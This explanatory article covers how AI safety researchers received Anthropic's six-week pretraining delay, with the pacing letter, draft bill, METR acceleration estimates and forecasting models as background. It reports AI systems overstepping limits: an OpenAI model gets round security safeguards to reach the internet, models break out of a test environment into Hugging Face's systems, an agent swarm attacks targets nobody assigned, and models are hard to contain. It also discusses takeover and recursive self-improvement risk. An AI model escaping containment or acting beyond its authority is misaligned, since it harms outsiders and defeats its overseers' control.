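# How the AI safety community received Anthropic's delay of pretraining to January 2027

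## What did Anthropic announce, and who is the AI safety community?

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, develops the Claude family of AI models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and use the time to improve safety and security. A frontier model is one at least as capable as any yet built. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record.

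The announcement particularly interested the AI safety community, which consists of the researchers, policy experts, forecasters and campaigners who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Some of them had urged AI companies for years to slow down. Their reactions to the delay depended a good deal on exactly what Anthropic had stopped doing, and understanding that requires some background on how companies build AI models.

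### Training, weights and alignment

A model such as Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs a vast body of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Later stages refine the model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. Anyone who steals the final weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

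Alignment is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Misalignment can stay hidden until a system gets more autonomy or capability (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A model that behaves well today therefore offers limited reassurance about a stronger successor.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to build better AI models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum. At the mundane end, models write code that filters training data or speeds up the arithmetic on a company's chips, as they have for years. At the far end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding what happens.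 He wrote that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to let it.

Anthropic is already partway along that spectrum. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which the company had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. For safety researchers, this makes alignment more pressing, because a misaligned model that does much of the work of building its successor can pass on its faults. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan in July that it would be "insane" to hand control of self-improvement to a system that is not clearly aligned.

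### The delay

Amodei announced the delay in one paragraph of a long essay, much of which is about a federal law he wants Congress to pass. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced the paragraph the same day on LessWrong, an internet forum where many safety researchers debate. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided that training the next generation of models called for "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It had therefore delayed pretraining, primarily to gain time to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment.

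Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted fairly plainly that the company was not ready in November to train the model it had planned to train then. His tense shows that the company had already decided on the delay, so some of the six weeks had probably passed before the public heard about it.

He also wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei, by contrast, presented Anthropic's delay as a step taken before anything went wrong.

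The delay will last at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. He did not name a model or give a launch date.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He wrote that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, Anthropic would lose about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a tenth and a quarter of its lead over China. He was measuring the delay by its effect on Anthropic's competitive position. Forecasters in the safety community instead estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, and their numbers were far smaller.

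A footnote to the essay gives one reason for the gap. Anthropic has not paused its smaller-scale internal research and development, and Amodei expects that work to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay", a line highlighted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Developers test ideas in small training runs before they commit to a large one, so a run that starts in January can use a better training recipe than it would have had in November. All current Claude models remain on sale.

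### Four measures, often confused

News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. ABC News led with the training of the next model. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the release of new ones. Both were right, because Amodei's essay described several voluntary steps that apply at different stages of a model's development and release.

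| Measure | What changes | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining delay | Anthropic starts training its next frontier model later | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Release hold | Anthropic keeps new frontier models from general release | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Waiting period | Anthropic does not use a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training each such model |
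| Staff moves | More than 100 technical employees leave capability teams for safety and security work, after dozens who moved earlier | Indefinitely, for the earlier group |

The release hold concerns what outsiders might do with a finished model. Misuse classifiers are automated filters that look for requests such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the hold delayed some launches. Constantin describes the hold as still in force on 30 November, while Rojas describes it in the past tense; Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. A release hold alone does little about recursive self-improvement, since a company can still use an unreleased model in its own laboratory. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had held back the full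 internal deployment of one frontier model until it could test the model further.

The waiting period targets self-improvement. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise that for two weeks after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. That wording allows the company to use the new model for safety research from the first day. Amodei called the period an experiment that might grow longer, and a "first small step" towards the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thought the waiting period more important than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would recur with every new frontier model, while the delay happens only once.

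The staff moves have no end date, so they may outlast January whatever happens to the training run. The staff come from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the running of finished models), and include several of Anthropic's most senior leads on capabilities. They will work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, objected that "this isn't just a delay" and pointed to these transfers as a real loss to the company. On security, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, a figure that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

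### Where "pacing" came from

The essay's title shares a word with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier the industry had learned that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz reprinted the letter with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. By one rough count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's.

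The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said that competitive pressure kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier together. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause. Mowshowitz thought one of the letter's key choices was to use "pacing" instead of older words such as "pause" and "shutdown", because people could sign without believing that the time to act had come.

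Two months later Amodei believed that it had. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two developments had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of AI agents had worked together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

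Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, and Amodei left the slowing to coordination. The November delay was a change because Anthropic was now holding back a training run without waiting for its rivals. It was a small change by the standard Amodei set in September, when he wrote about what the field could do with an extra year or two.

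### The race to the top

Amodei defends Anthropic's decision to build frontier AI, a technology it fears, with an argument he calls the "Race to the Top". He restated it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) before discussing the delay. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk from the whole industry if its rivals copy its practices.

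He describes several ways this happens. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed public analyses of risk improve outside oversight. He dwells most on recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

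Amodei explicitly rejects the idea that the Race to the Top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Even people who defend the company often misread it this way. RogerDearnaley, the LessWrong commenter who defended the November measures, described Anthropic's aim as developing AI safely "before someone else can do it unsafely".

Amodei concedes a difficulty with the theory: a company influences its rivals more when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. He maintains that a company can still influence its rivals from behind, though less powerfully. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that if a company can race to the top from second place, the case for racing to build the most powerful systems is weaker. Mowshowitz also considers the standard Anthropic treats as the "top" far too low, which would leave rivals who match it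 still unsafe. Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and it shows companies copying practices that help them recruit. It is less clear whether they would copy a practice that slows them down, which the delay will test.

The theory also limits what Amodei will offer. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

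### The AI safety community

The AI safety community has no membership list or common spokesman. Some of its members work at nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, is among the most pessimistic. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo work, forecasts how fast AI will advance, and the Midas Project acts as a watchdog on the AI companies. Others are mainly independent writers, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Many work at AI companies, including Anthropic itself, so the community overlaps with the company it was judging. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research on the inner workings of models, signed the July letter, as did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

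Members of the AI safety community agree much more about the danger of AI than about what to do about it. Soares described experts as divided over whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 per cent, and people whose estimates differ that much will want different things from an AI company. Reactions to the July letter had already shown these differences four months before the delay. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and endorsed every word. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose wisely. Soares went through it clause by clause and found it decent by the standards of 2024, but still "softpedaling".

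## Why had so many safety advocates turned against Anthropic before the delay?

In 2021 seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders felt OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had played a part.

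Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reason to try to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected risks to humanity. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and for most of its five years it counted safety researchers and policy experts among its closest allies.

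Those allies knew Anthropic feared the technology it was building. In March 2023 the company stated that nobody yet knew how to make powerful AI systems reliably safe, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Its supporters hoped that a company run by worried people would act differently from its rivals once caution became expensive. Some effective altruists had doubted that it would well before 2026. They complained that Anthropic had let early investors and staff believe it would stay slightly behind the frontier, and then released models it advertised as leading.

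Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Its relations with the safety community got much worse over the next nine months.

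### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.

Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than that line suggests. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves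 whether to develop such capabilities.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He forfeited that equity and so no longer gained from a high valuation of the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he revealed no particular failure. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive, and that it helped them justify pushing ahead.

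Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future AI that becomes far more capable by repeatedly improving itself.

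Most of the public had not heard any of this before, though safety researchers had, and many of them would give a higher number than Hubinger's. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the evening of 9 September. Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, attributed its reach partly to the Hugging Face attack in July and to people's experience of AI agents, which had made talk of losing control of AI sound less like science fiction. The timing also helped, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

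Other current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar warnings, and the story led the news for a week. Altman said that OpenAI favoured a slowdown coordinated across the industry. Within days, Amodei published his own call for one, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) credited the chief executives' statements with increasing public attention further in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

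Anthropic's reputation rested on being more willing than other AI companies to talk about catastrophe and accept regulation. That became awkward by mid-September, when its main rival was also talking about a slowdown and politicians were listening. Advocates who had once welcomed modest laws as the most they could get began to ask for much more. On 8 October the newsletter Transformer ran an article in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

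### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson said the draft put into legal language proposals the company had promoted openly since June.

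Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's draft federal bill would preempt, or override, state laws. It would have displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all govern frontier AI, but left state laws on child safety and some other matters in place. Hashim (2026) noted in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, treated most state laws in much the same way. Unlike that bill, Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

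An advocate might accept that trade in return for a strong federal power to stop dangerous models, but the draft offered a weak one. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

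The procedure was slow as well. Independent evaluators would assess each company and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk. To stop the company, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the company, its users and the public.

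Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, noticed that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He concluded that the bill would probably make it even harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model, and wrote that it had made him "viscerally angry".

Other critics objected to the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluated, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would have required a new act of Congress. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had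 recently said that AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement the following year.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, found it stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. But he concluded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the draft would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

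Anthropic's draft bill caused more anger than a mediocre bill from any other AI company would have, because Anthropic had argued for years that a company at the frontier gains influence in Washington and can use it to push for laws that match the danger. Many safety advocates had tolerated its work on capabilities partly for that reason. The draft let them compare what Anthropic asked for in private with what it had told them in public, at a moment when Congress was unusually willing to act. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-promoting AI company.

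Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the response with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to show that states keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators. The thresholds for damage and deaths came straight from California law, and he agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded less on blocking models, comparing the problem to urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants and saying courts should guard against abuse of such a substantial power.

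Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace hazards do ordinary amounts of harm, which a court can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He therefore thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the government had already done this once, clumsily and without a formal procedure, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That episode may help explain the draft, which both Mowshowitz and Hashim thought Anthropic had written partly to protect itself from a hostile administration. Their reading also supports the critics' point that the company's own interests had shaped its safety policy.

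Calvin then widened the complaint. He published a list of nine things that made him wonder what Anthropic now was. Several concerned its growth and its use of AI to develop AI:

- an in-house team to design chips
- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research
- the company's statement that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks

Other complaints concerned Anthropic's conduct. Calvin cited the February policy change and a separate compliance framework that set no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also cited a letter in which the company told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were due to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. The last complaint was about the leaked bill.

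Some of these items would apply to any large AI company, which was arguably Calvin's point. Amodei replied at length, defending the company's record and conceding some mistakes. Mowshowitz welcomed the reply and thought Anthropic could be better than the alternatives while still falling short of what the situation required.

### How fast was Anthropic moving?

Until then, the argument had mostly been about Anthropic's promises and politics. On 5 November the evaluator METR published figures on safety researchers' biggest worry, how much AI was already speeding up AI development.

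A small METR team had spent 11 weeks between August and October examining internal performance data on released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of improvement. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

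The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

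That reason is fair on safety grounds, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would help everyone go faster. Not publishing it also meant that safety advocates had to take METR's word for the most important number in the debate. News reports dropped most of the qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported the doubling alongside recent calls to slow down, including Amodei's own.

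METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its published risk report, the company had acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It gave METR a more detailed private version, and Brinsa (2026) compared the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

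The public wording was accurate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. But the difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so a company close to that threshold had a reason to prefer one description over the other. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

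Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The threshold applies if the company either observes a large enough acceleration or expects one. Anthropic wrote that it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So the company and METR still differed somewhat on how much acceleration had already happened. But Anthropic was now telling prospective investors that its AI research had reached, or would soon reach, the speed at which its own policy called for extra caution.

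### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released a three-sentence declaration against the company. CAIS had already criticised the February change of policy. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had described a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development tempts companies to loosen their commitments again.

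The main charge in *The MisAnthropic Statement* is that Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could escape human control and concentrate power, "yet races to build it first". The statement also accuses the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject what it describes as the company's reckless attempt to amass power.

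They accuse Anthropic of inconsistency for racing after it had warned about recursive self-improvement, not of being more careless than its competitors. According to an introduction above the text, its rivals are racing as well, but Anthropic is singled out because only it presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

Parts of the charge fit the facts. Anthropic had warned of the danger, and METR's figures and the S-1 showed that it was using AI to speed up its own research. CAIS added that the company pitched recursive self-improvement (RSI) to investors as a core advantage. But Amodei distinguishes the help from AI that Anthropic already uses heavily from "full RSI", which he says no company should allow. On that view, Anthropic is not racing to build the thing it warns about. Its critics reply, in effect, that a company that doubles its pace by automating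 research is moving towards full RSI, whatever it intends to do when it gets there. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic publicly explained its February change when it made it.

Many signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement had little to do with AI safety. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, found that they included safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned for years to slow AI down, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos" and opposes regulating AI. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

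The website names 92 signatories. Judging by their affiliations, roughly a quarter work mainly on AI safety, including Nate Soares of MIRI, David Krueger of Evitable, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and the leaders of the protest group PauseAI. Many of the others are prominent in other fields, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, about a dozen mathematicians, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal.

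Such different people could sign because the text doesn't demand a pause, a law or a ban. Somebody who thinks Anthropic's draft bill was far too weak can call it self-serving, and so can somebody who suspects that any AI law Anthropic supports is meant to hobble smaller competitors. The names of the researchers who signed are therefore better evidence of how safety researchers felt than the total number of signatures.

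That total had reached about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported, and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic was in the news every day that week, and Hendrycks was counting signatures on his own organisation's statement.

### The last days before the delay

Anthropic and its critics both made their case publicly on 19 November, the day the company made its stock market debut. In New York, Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Nasdaq that Anthropic was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Outside its San Francisco headquarters, more than 100 protesters, with Coxon among the speakers, demanded a ban on recursive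 self-improvement. The protest was small for a company that ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion. But the protesters had a specific demand, unlike the MisAnthropic signatories, and Anthropic's own leaders had described recursive self-improvement as dangerous.

Five days later, on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

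Axios did not establish how many employees held these fears, but its report weakened the common defence that the people who know Anthropic's models best are comfortable with what the company is doing. Hubinger had already shown in September that at least one senior researcher was not comfortable with it.

On 28 November, two days before Amodei announced the delay, Fortune published Nolan's account of the split. Nolan wrote that some prominent figures in the once-sympathetic safety field now saw Anthropic as a threat instead of an ally. The harshest was Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which writes safety benchmarks for the industry. Adler said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

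Anyone who expects the first company to reach full recursive self-improvement to lose control of it would consider that company the most dangerous, even if it had the best reputation for safety, as Anthropic did. METR had just found Anthropic accelerating sharply, and a good reputation helps a company hire the people who would get it there. But Adler was describing his own acquaintances, and nobody had polled the field. Many safety researchers still worked at Anthropic.

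An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had sought a race to the top on safety and wanted to prove that a careful developer can also do well in business. "We remain true to our vision", the spokesperson said.

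## How much time did safety researchers think the delay would buy?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because he compared it with the gaps between competitors. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and at most about a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. The gap between American companies could be as little as one month, in which case Anthropic would lose its lead.

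These figures are close to the most time Anthropic could lose from the delay, because they assume that it makes no progress for 42 days while everyone else carries on as before. Amodei expects the company's smaller-scale research, which has not stopped, to make up some of the lost time. OpenAI has also had delays. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, reckoned that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about the same amount of time that autumn.

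A slower American frontier also slows China somewhat. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. A month before the announcement, Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage was computing power rather than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI improves, computing power turns more directly into research speed, because it runs both the AIs doing the research and their experiments. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the American advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

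All this means the delay sets Anthropic and the United States back less. Unfortunately, if it slows progress only a little, it also gains little time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, had defined pacing as delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. By that definition, the value of a delay depends on how much later dangerous AI arrives because of it, regardless of how far Anthropic falls behind its rivals.

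### The estimate of two to three days

The day after the announcement, Lifland reported that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's 42-day pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version of the model, which simulates a leading AI company in three stages. In the first stage, AI takes over the company's coding. The forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, and adjust the trend for changes in computing power, staff and help from AI. In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself.

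Two milestones from the model matter for the estimates. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human researcher's research taste and can fully automate AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as the best human specialists, so it could automate nearly all white-collar work. The forecasters calculate the TED-AI milestone only roughly, because their model is mainly about AI research and they have to extrapolate from that to other kinds of work.

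The model relies on a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, explains it as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with half the computing power, the developer's effective compute has doubled.

Software efficiency, S, grows in the model according to

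dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where R is research effort, meaning research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company runs experiments, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. Progress therefore speeds up only if research effort grows faster than S^β. AI can make that happen, because better models raise R, and a higher R produces better models.

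Delaying a pretraining run has little effect on this loop. Anthropic still has its chips, researchers and existing models, and keeps using them to improve the training recipe for the January run. If algorithms became five times as efficient each year, six weeks of research would get about 20 per cent more out of the same chips in the January run. The company gains a little more if it uses the idle chips for experiments in the meantime.

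Anthropic's researchers do lose six weeks of help from the new model. If it would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one does, getting it 42 days late sets them back about two and a half days. If it would make research 30 per cent faster, the loss is just under ten days, and if it would double the speed of research, 21 days. The loss depends heavily on how much one new model helps, but it stays well below 42 days even if the model is very helpful.

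Amodei wrote that continuing research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, whereas Lifland estimated that it would recover about 94 per cent. They may well be thinking of different dates. Anthropic's next model could easily come out several weeks late, but the capabilities that worry forecasters are probably some models further on, and by then the company will have had time to make up most of the delay.

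Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. It could do so by overrating what a company can achieve without a new pretrained model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2 December 2026) addresses that problem. It responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper considers a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. This is much stronger than Anthropic's delay, since it would last longer and bind every company that adopted it.

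Larsen and his co-authors still thought limiting pretraining was worse than other ways of pacing, because developers could continue with post-training, the later stages that refine a pretrained model. They were unsure how far post-training can go without better pretraining, but found it plausible that it could already turn today's pretrained models into a SAR, which could then build smarter AIs despite the limit. If post-training soon stops producing gains, delaying a pretraining run would buy more than two or three days.

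Larsen and colleagues also worried about what they call an overhang. During a limit, researchers go on discovering better algorithms that their company may not yet use in a large run. Someone may leak or steal these algorithms in the meantime, and when the limit ends, the company uses them all at once and catches up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still thought a temporary limit was worth having unless the faster progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. But the overhang means that a pause can last much longer than the delay it causes.

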